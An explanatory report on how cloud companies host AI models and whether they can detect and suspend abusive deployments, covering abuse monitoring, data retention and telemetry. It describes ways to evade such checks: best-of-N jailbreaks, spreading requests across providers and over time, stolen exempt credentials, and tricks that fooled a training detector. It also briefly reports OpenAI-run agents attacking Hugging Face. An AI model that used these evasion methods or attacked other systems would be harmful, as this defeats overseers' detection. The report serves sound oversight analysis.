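# Cloud providers' ability to suspend harmful AI deployments

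## How AI models are hosted in the cloud and who controls them

A cloud provider is a company that runs data centres and sells access to their computers over the internet. Most large AI models run on such computers, and a few companies own most of the computers. If a model does serious harm, for instance by breaking into other firms' networks at a user's request, the company hosting it can in principle withdraw the model, close the customer's account or switch off the machines. It is less clear whether the company could do this in practice and in time, because it would have to notice the harm, identify the customer behind it, have the right and the will to act, and then keep the system from restarting elsewhere. Much of this depends on how the model came to be on its machines, because a cloud company that runs a model itself knows and controls far more than one that only rents out the hardware.

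### What a cloud provider does

The Atlantic Council's *Cloudbusting*, a think-tank paper on trust in the cloud, describes cloud computing as metered, on-demand access to computing resources. Customers specify workloads, which are defined sets of computing tasks, and the provider decides where and how to run them. Some customers get a virtual machine, which is software that imitates a whole computer. Others get only a function, such as data storage, and never learn what hardware it runs on. The industry sorts its products in the same way. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provides a bare machine on which the customer installs its own software. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds the operating system and tools, so the customer supplies only its program. Software as a service provides a finished application.

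The largest cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Smaller companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out GPUs, the processors that much of AI runs on.

AI developers need cloud providers because their models require tens of thousands of processors, both for training and for inference (running a finished model to produce answers or actions). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes the renting to the upfront cost of a large data centre and to economies of scale, and adds that training a large model requires chips that are physically close together. The power drawn by OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which uses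 OpenAI's disclosures. Roughly half of the 2025 capacity went to inference.

Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A deployment needs both, and often one company holds the weights while another holds the hardware.

### Five hosting arrangements

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, usually run their models in data centres owned by other companies. The developer installs the model's weights on rented machines, operates the service and can check requests for abuse. It knows its own account holders, but when another business has built an app on the model, the developer may know only that business. The cloud provider deals with the developer as a single, very large customer. It can shut down that customer's machines, which would cut off every user who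 depends on them, but it cannot easily identify one abusive user among millions.

A cloud company may also sell the same model through its own managed service, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google Vertex AI, where customers send requests to the model without handling any machines. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the cloud company bills the customer for Claude, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the fee at about 16 cents on the dollar for 2025. A cloud company therefore holds the customer's account for nearly half of Anthropic's business, and it can refuse that customer or stop selling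 the model without touching the machines that run Anthropic's own service.

Managed services also offer open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* reports that in late 2025 Bedrock had 18 of them, and Google had added Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from Chinese developers, to its catalogue. The cloud company runs the model, and the customer's software sends requests to it through a network address called an endpoint. The original developer need not be involved in the daily running, so the cloud company may be the only party able to watch for abuse. It can close the endpoint at any time, but it cannot recall the weights, so a customer with some technical skill can run the same model on other hardware.

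A customer can also rent GPUs and run its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI technically do the same, but large developers like them have reputations to protect and staff who look for misuse. A customer renting a few dozen GPUs may be a university, a start-up or a criminal with a stolen credit card, and it may be running a model it trained itself or an open-weight model whose safeguards it has removed. The provider knows who pays and how heavily the machines are used. This usage data can serve as some evidence, but the provider does not ordinarily see which model is running or what users ask it.

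Colocation data centres, which only house a customer's hardware, are the furthest removed from the AI models running in them. The building's owner supplies space, power, cooling and network links, while the servers belong to the tenant or a leasing company. In practice, the owner can intervene only by cutting the power or the network. Anthropic may come to depend more on such data centres. It has $161.2 billion in equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, according to the Hindustan Times, and chips that a developer leases directly still need to be housed somewhere.

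| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Who knows the end user | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service on rented machines | The developer, on the cloud company's hardware | The developer | The developer, or the business whose app the person uses | The developer, user by user; the cloud company, by cutting off the developer's machines |
| Third-party model on a managed model service | The developer owns them; the cloud company usually runs a copy | The cloud company's systems; the developer too if the terms provide for it | The cloud customer, whom the cloud company knows in turn | The cloud company, by customer or by model; the developer, by withdrawing its model |
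| Open-weight model on a managed endpoint | The cloud company and anyone else with a copy | The cloud company's systems | The cloud customer | The cloud company, on its own service only |
| Customer's own model on rented GPUs | The customer | The customer | The customer | The customer; the cloud company, by closing the account or taking back the machines |
| Data centre that houses the customer's hardware | The customer | The customer | The customer | The customer; the building's owner, by cutting power or network links |

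The table simplifies these arrangements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. One of those customers may be a software firm with thousands of users. The machine's owner, the contract holder and the company that knows the user are then three different companies, and if a complaint reaches the wrong one, that company has to pass it on.

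### Who owns the machines

Businesses spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year before, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AWS took 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, or 61% together. AI services accounted for about a third of the market. Over the year, AWS lost three percentage points and Microsoft one, while Google gained three, so their combined share hardly changed, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*. Oracle and Alibaba follow with 4% each, SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI) with 3% and CoreWeave with 2%. Neoclouds together had only 5% of the whole market in the first quarter but a considerably larger share of its AI segments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud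 revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026).

Cloud computing looks more concentrated when measured by chips instead of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also estimates that Google was the largest single owner, because of the chips it designed itself, and that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The data do not cover every owner in the world.

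Cloud revenue and chip counts are both imperfect measures of who hosts AI models. Cloud revenue includes ordinary websites and databases. The chip count includes Meta, which has no cloud division, and processors that rank advertisements and search results. The best-known AI developers also don't use all of the available capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably had under half. The hyperscalers are a chokepoint because a great many deployments depend on them, but plenty of capacity lies outside any one company's control, and a customer who loses one host may find another.

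More is known about the leading developers. The figures below are Epoch AI's median estimates of their computing capacity in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The margins of error are wide, and those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
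| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta, with some rented from Google and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

Google, Meta and SpaceX run their own data centres, so no outside host could suspend most of their AI divisions' work. The companies would have to do it themselves. SpaceX now also rents capacity to a company that sells rival models. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* reported that Anthropic took over the full capacity of a SpaceX data centre in May 2026.

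Anthropic's filing shows how many hosts a single developer can have. It has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that a draft of the filing also mentioned up to $86 billion for two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda. None of these providers could take Claude off the internet alone, but losing Amazon or Google would seriously harm Anthropic, which says that moving its workloads would be costly and slow.

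Under the May 2026 terms of the SpaceX contract, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's filing, either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Later amendments added binding periods that end in January and March 2027, after which the 90-day exit applies again, according to the Russian-language news report *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026). Ninety days is a reasonable time in which to end a business relationship, but it is too long to wait when a model is already doing damage, so a host also needs a quicker right to suspend.

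### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues make the fullest case for giving cloud companies a formal part in AI safety. They argue that governments were writing rules for AI developers while relying largely on the developers' own reports to check compliance. Compute providers stand between governments and developers. A few providers serve many AI firms, and they can tell from the size of customers' bills which ones warrant a regulator's attention. Governments already use private companies in this way. Banks check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and airlines verify passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding. Heim and colleagues propose four similar roles for compute providers.

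As securers, providers would protect model weights and other secrets from theft. This matters for suspension because nobody can suspend a stolen model that runs on the thief's own hardware. The paper rates the usual defences as adequate against opportunists but not against expert, well-funded attackers.

As record keepers, cloud providers would retain basic information about who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace an incident to a real person or company. They already collect most of this information for billing.

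As verifiers, cloud providers would check that a customer is who it claims to be, that a supposed weather simulation is not really the training of a large AI model, and that the amount of compute matches what the customer declared. Heim and colleagues think these checks are likely to be feasible for very large workloads. When they wrote, a provider could check what data went into a model, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, only by looking directly at the customer's code or data.

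Providers would also act as enforcers, denying compute to customers who break the law or the provider's own terms. A complete cut-off would be the most severe measure. A provider could instead turn off only the workload that causes concern, much as a bank can hold one payment for review and leave the account open. It could also reduce the customer's compute, slow its access during an investigation, impose a fine, or withhold capacity for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

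These milder sanctions are attractive because they do less damage to bystanders and a provider that is unsure of its facts can reverse them. But they require more knowledge than a cut-off does. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible and already common. They rate stopping a particular model, or one that has begun to behave dangerously, as impossible at the time of writing without seeing the customer's code or data. Yet the paper's examples of enforcement include disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A provider of rented GPUs could do that by shutting the whole account, but it would be unlikely to find the worm unless somebody told it which account to shut.

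The difficulty is much smaller on a managed model service, where the cloud company loaded the model and knows which one is running. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, saying only that the four roles could help there too. They also limit their scope to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and to customers with very large workloads. This spares small customers the paperwork, but it also leaves out a fraudster running a modest open-weight model on a few GPUs. Even large customers, they expect, could evade oversight by splitting work among several providers or moving it to a country with laxer rules. They propose common reporting standards and international agreement as remedies, but acknowledge that they have not worked out the international law.

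The American scheme they hoped to build on did not last. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The European Union's AI Act, the other law the paper discussed, began to take effect in 2024, but its duties fall mainly on the firms that develop, sell and deploy AI systems. Neither measure left cloud companies with a general duty to verify what their customers run. Providers still keep records for billing and close accounts that break their terms.

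## How managed model services detect abuse

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all monitor their managed model services for abuse, using automated and human checks of requests and outputs to find forbidden uses. The three systems have similar parts but differ in how much traffic the company keeps, whose staff may read it and which customers can avoid the checks. These rules can also vary between models in the same catalogue.

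### From a request to a warning

Suppose a company has built a chatbot on a cloud-hosted model, and a user asks the chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's network. The cloud company's customer is the chatbot's maker, so the cloud company does not know who the user is.

If the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model in Microsoft Foundry, a content filter checks the prompt and the answer in real time. It uses classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories. Microsoft lists four categories of harm, including hate, sexual content and violence, and the filter grades what it finds by severity. Customers choose how severe a passage must be before the filter blocks it, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter partly or fully off.

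The filter keeps no copy of what it checks, so it can refuse a request but cannot distinguish a curious user from one who has tried repeatedly. To identify repeated misuse, Microsoft scores each customer's use over time. The score depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour appears deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, raise the score.

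When the signs of abuse are strong enough, Microsoft may have a language model review a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs. The model confirms or rejects the finding and stores nothing. If its confidence is too low, or it is unavailable, authorised Microsoft employees may read the material on secured workstations, with a manager's approval. Once Microsoft has confirmed enough abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse, or a failure to deal with it, can lead to suspension. In the hospital example, the email would go to the chatbot's maker, who would then have to find the user.

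Amazon Bedrock also starts by running requests through classifiers. According to the June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, they assign each input and output a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS uses the results to look for recurring behaviour. At that time, AWS stored no prompts and its staff read none. The November version makes exceptions for particular models. For OpenAI's models, except four open-weight ones, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days so that automated tools can analyse it later. For Claude Fable, a line of models that Anthropic considers riskier than its earlier ones, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its employees may read the flagged part.

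AWS emails the customer when it suspects a violation, and it may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply. It handles child sexual abuse material separately, and may block the request at once, review the image and report it to the authorities.

AWS asks for the customer's consent before it keeps this traffic. Under AWS's *Data retention* rules, each customer chooses a retention mode. The modes range from "none", to a default that follows each model's own policy, to one that lets AWS staff review the data. A project's setting overrides the account's. Customers without a special exemption can use Claude Fable only in the human-review mode, and Bedrock returns an error if they call it under a stricter setting. Their administrators can forbid every mode except "none", which blocks the whole company from using Fable.

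Google sorts the models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) into three groups. For ordinary models, it runs automated classifiers and may log a customer's prompts if they look suspicious. It keeps these for up to 90 days, up from 30 days in mid-2025. For "Google Frontier Models", so far only a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive", it may log prompts and responses whether or not they look suspicious. For other developers' models that it designates "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs everything for up to 30 days. An authorised person at the customer must accept these terms once for each project. Google employees may read flagged prompts and contact the customer, and suspension can follow.

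None of the three companies sets a deadline in these rules for the customer's reply. Much of the analysis also happens after the model has answered. The filters can stop a harmful answer before the user sees it, but the rest of the process is better suited to misuse that continues for weeks than to an attack that ends within hours.

The table below compares the rules that affect stored data. The Bedrock and Google rules date from November 2026, and most of Microsoft's date from the spring.

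| Service and model | What the company logs | For how long | Who may read it | Does it reach the developer? | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry: OpenAI models | Prompts and outputs held for human review | Microsoft's current rules give no period | Authorised Microsoft employees | No | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme |
| Foundry: Claude Fable | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, mainly after a flag | Yes | Eligible customers, for a limited time |
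| Bedrock: OpenAI models, except four open-weight ones | Flagged traffic | Up to 30 days | Automated tools | No | Eligible customers, on request |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable | All traffic | Up to 30 days | AWS employees, after a flag | No | Eligible customers, until the end of 2026 |
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | – | Nobody | No | No need |
| Google: ordinary Google models | Suspicious prompts | Up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees | Google is the developer | Customers with a Master Agreement, automatically |
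| Google: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Google employees, after a flag | Google is the developer | Master Agreement customers escape human review but not logging |
| Google: "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Authorised Google employees, after a flag | Developers' automated tools analyse the logs | Projects that the developer approves |

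In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, a Microsoft employee told Simon (2025) that the company's retention period was 30 days, but Microsoft gives no figure in its current privacy rules.

Google's rules are stricter for Claude Fable than for its own cyber-permissive Gemini model. The "cyber-permissive" label suggests that the Gemini model refuses fewer hacking requests, so it would seem to need more scrutiny. Yet a large customer can use it without a Google employee reading the customer's prompts, and the logs stay in the customer's cloud environment.

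### Two sets of rules for one model

A customer who uses Claude through Amazon or Google accepts Anthropic's terms as well as the cloud company's acceptable-use policy, the part of its contract that lists forbidden uses. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* collects the developers' licences, which apply alongside AWS's service terms. An older version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock required customers to follow AWS's policies, so breaking those policies also broke the contract with Anthropic. In the same terms, Anthropic disclaimed responsibility for Bedrock itself.

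The cloud company does most of the enforcement. AWS says its automated systems may look for violations of its own policy or the model developer's. Google also uses its monitoring to enforce Anthropic's commercial terms. The model's developer can decide how strict the monitoring must be. AWS employees review Claude Fable traffic because Anthropic made human review a condition of selling the model, and AWS consults Anthropic before exempting a customer from review.

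In Microsoft Foundry, responsibility for detecting abuse depends on who sells the model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models itself, and its own staff enforce its code of conduct for them. Customers who use Claude agree to Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic processes the prompts and screens for harmful content. Microsoft supplies the endpoint, collects billing data, and gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume. Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly, but not Anthropic's models or the open models in its catalogue. So when someone reports misuse of Claude in Foundry to Microsoft, Microsoft holds the customer's account but Anthropic has the evidence.

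All of these arrangements leave some duties with the customer. AWS holds customers responsible for what their own users type and for what the model produces. The Carnegie Endowment's *Content Moderation*, an overview written before chatbots became common, described a similar arrangement for websites. Cloud companies tried to pass moderation to their business customers, while regulators and the public increasingly turned to the cloud companies when those customers would not act. The overview called the division of responsibility "somewhat unclear". The contracts for AI models are more explicit, but providers still rely on customers to police their own users.

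### Whether a developer can see misuse on another company's platform

Microsoft states that OpenAI has no access to the prompts and outputs of customers who use OpenAI's models on Azure, and that these models do not interact with OpenAI's own services. Microsoft also processes the prompts for many other models that it runs for customers. If a criminal moved from ChatGPT to an OpenAI model on Azure, OpenAI could not see their activity there unless Microsoft chose to share information about it.

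Model developers' access to Bedrock customer data changed during 2026. AWS runs each developer's models in special accounts that, AWS says, the developers cannot access. Until June, developers could expect at most classifier metrics, which AWS said it might compile and share. Anthropic then launched Claude Fable 5, and AWS announced that Anthropic would require 30-day data retention for this model and future ones of similar capability. Customers had to choose a mode called "provider data share", in which they instructed AWS to retain their data and share it with the developer.

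InfoQ (2026) reported that this was unwelcome to customers who had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed inside it. AWS withdrew the models after three days on sale for a different reason, a US export-control directive. By 2 September, AWS had removed wording about transferring customers' content to Anthropic for abuse detection, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to contracts. AWS employees now do the reviewing, and AWS says that it does not currently support sharing content with developers. The old mode still exists as a setting, but choosing it sends nothing to Anthropic.

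The new rule gives Bedrock customers more privacy but leaves Anthropic dependent on AWS to notice misuse of Claude there. AWS's reviewers may do this well, but Anthropic's staff are more likely to recognise a new jailbreak because Anthropic built the model and sees attacks on it elsewhere. They cannot search Bedrock's logs for one.

Anthropic can itself see some of what customers do with Claude in Foundry. Microsoft says Anthropic operates the model, although it runs in Azure. A second InfoQ (2026) article reported that automatic safeguards can also flag a conversation for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team. Some content can therefore leave Azure even when the customer has chosen the "Hosted on Azure" option. The same article quotes a consultant on Reddit who said a large Dutch bank bars its staff from using Claude through Foundry because of these data arrangements. That is an anonymous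 anecdote, but Microsoft had similar doubts. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported in June that Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of Fable while its lawyers studied the retention rules.

Google and Anthropic give different accounts of how data is handled on Google's service. Google says customers must enable sharing of Fable 5 data with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's automated tools analyse the logs on Google's machines, and Google says developers run such tools. But neither company makes clear whether Anthropic's staff can read a suspicious conversation there.

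Because of these differences, a hacker who spread one campaign over chatbots on Foundry, Bedrock and Google would leave some records of it in logs that Anthropic controls and others in logs that only Amazon's staff can read. Employees of the companies may well warn one another, but the monitoring rules do not create a common log.

### Where detection fails

Some abuse can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and data extortion are even harder to detect, because each step can look like ordinary office or programming work. Someone planning to extort a hospital might ask for a network scanner, a summary of medical files and an email demanding payment, each on a different day.

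This is Anthropic's main argument for keeping all traffic instead of only the flagged part. A service that stores no prompts can still count how often its classifiers raised an alarm, and Microsoft's scoring does something like this. But if every request looks harmless, the classifiers raise no alarms, and an investigator needs the text of the earlier requests to see how they fit together. For the same reason, Anthropic's 30-day limit may be too short. An attacker can spread requests over a longer period, and the early ones will be deleted unless something attracts attention sooner and the company keeps the record for an investigation.

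This kind of analysis is not available for most models on Bedrock. AWS keeps no traffic from Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's strongest models in the spring of 2026, whatever the customer's settings. On Google's service, the "Advanced AI" rules apply to Opus 4.8 only when a customer uses it within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for vetted security work. A vetted security tester is therefore monitored more closely than an anonymous buyer of the same model, presumably because the tester has access to more dangerous abilities.

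Microsoft lets some customers apply for an exemption called modified abuse monitoring, under which it stops storing prompts for review and people no longer review them. Automated checks may still run while the model is answering, and if they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft says detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. It sets stricter conditions for some advanced models.

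Google's exemption for ordinary models automatically covers every customer with a Master Agreement, a contract that large organisations usually negotiate. In September 2025 Google Cloud tied the exemption to invoiced billing instead, and other customers could request one by filling in a form. Both criteria depend on the customer's business arrangements with Google rather than its use of the model.

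Such exemptions are reasonable because hospitals, banks and law firms handle secrets that they may have no right to show to a cloud company's staff. Large customers are also easier to trace and have more to lose than someone with a prepaid card. But they have many employees and many users of their own, and criminals can steal their credentials. The network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used other customers' credentials to get into Azure OpenAI, and a criminal who did the same with an exempt account would also get its exemption.

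Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, which applies to Claude Fable on every cloud, requires 30-day data retention but temporarily lets eligible organisations use the model with zero data retention. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is then due to replace it, with monitoring data stored in cloud space that the customer controls. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and usage policy apply throughout, but until the replacement arrives, nobody can review exempt customers' past conversations for patterns of abuse.

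Resale makes abuse even harder to detect, because Microsoft's human reviewers work from records sorted by customer, and a reseller's thousands of users all appear under one account. A few dangerous requests may be hard to notice among so many ordinary ones. *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024) announced a tool that helps Microsoft's customers find abusive users among their own. It gives each user an abuse score from 0 to 1, and Microsoft advises the customer to check a high score against other evidence before slowing or suspending the user. The tool depends on identifiers that the customer chooses to send. A careless or dishonest reseller can leave them out, and Microsoft must then either accept the reseller's explanation or act against the whole account.

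Exemptions can pass down the same chain. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer their own eligible business customers zero data retention with Fable. Those customers may have no direct dealings with Anthropic or the cloud company.

Better records would not settle every case, because the same words can come from an offender or from somebody trying to stop one. AWS says that its safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the example of police analysts who review threatening messages. Loosening a filter so that it doesn't get in the analysts' way also helps the people they are investigating. All three services contact customers before most suspensions so that they can ask what the customer is doing. An honest customer can usually explain its use, but explanations can be made up, and the monitoring rules do not specify how the companies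 check them.

### Enforcement counts and error rates

The monitoring rules of Microsoft, AWS and Google contain no enforcement figures, such as the number of customers warned or suspended, the share of traffic flagged by classifiers, or the time a review takes. They also contain no error rates for harmless customers flagged by mistake or abusers missed. Writing about the older web-hosting business, the Carnegie Endowment noted that the law often did not require cloud companies to disclose how they moderated content.

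A count of suspensions would be useful but hard to interpret alone, since a low number could mean that customers behave well or that the provider rarely catches abuse. A better measure would be tests in which outsiders run simulated attacks through ordinary accounts, accounts exempt from human review, and resellers, then record how many the provider detects and how quickly. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption lets through a few more abusers or most of them.

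## What providers can see of AI work on rented GPUs

A company that rents out GPUs has no prompts to check, so it learns about a customer's work mostly from billing records and telemetry, which is data collected from its machines, such as power draw, processor load and network traffic. The provider can use these records to tell how hard the machines are working and, with some effort, whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, but it can learn very little from them about what the model is for.

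### What the records contain

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues interviewed six large and small providers about the data they keep. Besides billing records of which hardware a customer had and for how long, many track power, processor load and the traffic between machines to keep the service running properly. They do not normally collect customers' code, data or training settings, and they design their systems so that staff cannot casually look at this information.

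The bill is the hardest record to falsify. If a customer reserves thousands of AI chips for three months and asks for the fastest network between them, it is probably training a large model. A customer that rents eight chips for a weekend could be using them for almost anything, including a student project, a chatbot or film rendering. The bill also includes hours when the chips sat idle.

Power draw shows whether chips are busy, since a working chip uses far more electricity than an idle one. But power draw does not rise in proportion to the number of calculations, so a provider has to calibrate for each type of chip before it can estimate computation this way. Processor load measures activity more directly, but high load alone does not identify AI work, because cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulations also keep a GPU busy.

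Traffic between machines shows which ones are working on the same job, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. On a shared cluster, however, it can be hard to tell whose traffic it is. *SAKURAONE* (2026), which describes a cluster used to develop language models, reports that the cluster's network switches counted traffic from all jobs together and took readings only once a minute, which smoothed out bursts lasting less than a second.

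Providers also meter traffic to the internet, and sometimes bill for it. Its volume and timing help show whether a machine is serving outside users or working with machines at another company, though encryption usually hides the content. A model probing other firms' networks might show up as a stream of connections to unfamiliar addresses, but so would a program collecting web pages for a search engine.

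### Estimating computation

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for working out how much computation a customer has used. The basic estimate is a multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), and each chip can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second. If utilisation, the share of that peak speed the software achieves, is 40%, the total is 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000, or about 10²⁴ operations.

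To estimate how many operations a customer ran, the provider can take the number of chips and the time from the bill, and the peak speed from the manufacturer, although the peak depends on the number format the software uses. A provider with only the bill must guess the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips actually reached, and a guess of 20% gives half the total that 40% would. Assuming 100% gives the most the customer could have run, 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Counters inside the chips allow a better estimate, but even that is only an upper limit for any one job, since some of the operations may belong to another.

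The total number of operations doesn't show what the customer used them for. Those 10²⁴ operations could be one training run, twenty smaller ones, or a month of answering questions from the public. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). The customer could therefore have trained a model on some body of text or run a finished model of the same size on three times as much text. The total also doesn't depend on what the text says, so a provider can't tell from it whether the text consists of fraudulent emails.

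Compute accounting is more useful for rules that apply above a certain amount of computation, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's revoked order, which is a hundred times the total in the example. To catch customers who split a training run among providers, Heim and colleagues recommend recording the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total computation used. A customer with enough capacity to cross the threshold can then be identified before any single provider records that much computation.

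No such threshold would catch a small deployment. Eight chips under the same conditions would perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations in a month, less than 1% of the example. A fraudster running an open-weight model on those eight chips could have the same bill, power use and internet traffic as a start-up testing a customer-service bot, and a large provider has many customers of that size. Larger systems can be just as hard to judge from hardware readings. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and power or processor readings would have done little to distinguish their work from other inference.

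### How training differs from inference

During training, a model processes a batch of data (the forward pass), and the software calculates how each weight should change to improve the result (the backward pass), then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these steps together and exchange their results before starting again.

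This makes power use rise and fall in a regular cycle during training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a phase of heavy calculation and high power followed by a phase of communication and lower power, with the whole cycle taking about a second. An inference server has no such regular cycle because users' requests continually join and leave its queue. The table lists this difference with other signs of large-scale training, several of them from Heim and colleagues.

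| Signal | Large training run | Inference service | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Thousands, with fast links | From one to many thousands | Adapting an existing model may take only a few chips |
| Processor load | Fairly constant for days or weeks | Rises and falls with demand | A popular service can be busy around the clock |
| Power draw | A regular cycle of about a second | Irregular | A slow meter misses the cycle, and other repetitive work can imitate it |
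| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regularly patterned | Light if the model fits on one machine | Large models are spread over several machines for inference too |
| Internet traffic | Little during the run | Frequent requests and answers | A model working through stored files needs little outside contact |

A training cluster also exchanges data with outside systems. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes the traffic among the chips from the traffic that brings in datasets, saves copies of the model and carries monitoring data. A provider that treated every large transfer as a sign of public use would therefore mistake some training for public use.

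A provider would need more than a graph of daily electricity load to tell training from inference. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) used artificial load profiles to study electricity supply. Its inference profile varied more over 24 hours than its training profile, but the average inference load was still 92% of the peak.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers number format an unreliable way to distinguish training from inference. Training was thought to need more precise numbers, but developers have trained large models with low-precision, 8-bit numbers. A provider could test more directly by watching the weights in memory, which change during training but not during inference. The paper estimates that this method might take up to three years to develop. It would also risk exposing much more of the customer's confidential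 information than a power meter does.

### Experiments on classifying workloads

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a monitor could detect AI training from the simplest readings. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature, processor load and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other work such as simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, to determine whether half a minute of readings came from training.

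The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and it mislabelled 3.06% of non-training work as training. That is impressive for such crude data, but a provider handles many jobs. If the same error rate applied to whole jobs, 10,000 customers who were not training anything would produce about 300 false alarms. Heim and colleagues had warned that a 5% error rate in earlier classifiers might be too high if each alarm could lead to a report to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari note that a provider can require stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. It would then miss more training.

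They also spent five rounds trying to fool their own classifier, retraining it after each round on the new tricks. They slowed the chips down, imitated the power pattern of mining, and slipped short bursts of training between long stretches of inference. To test the classifier on unfamiliar tricks, they left out one family at a time. Average accuracy on the unseen families was 92%. Training spread over several GPUs was the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or better, because communication between the chips gave further clues.

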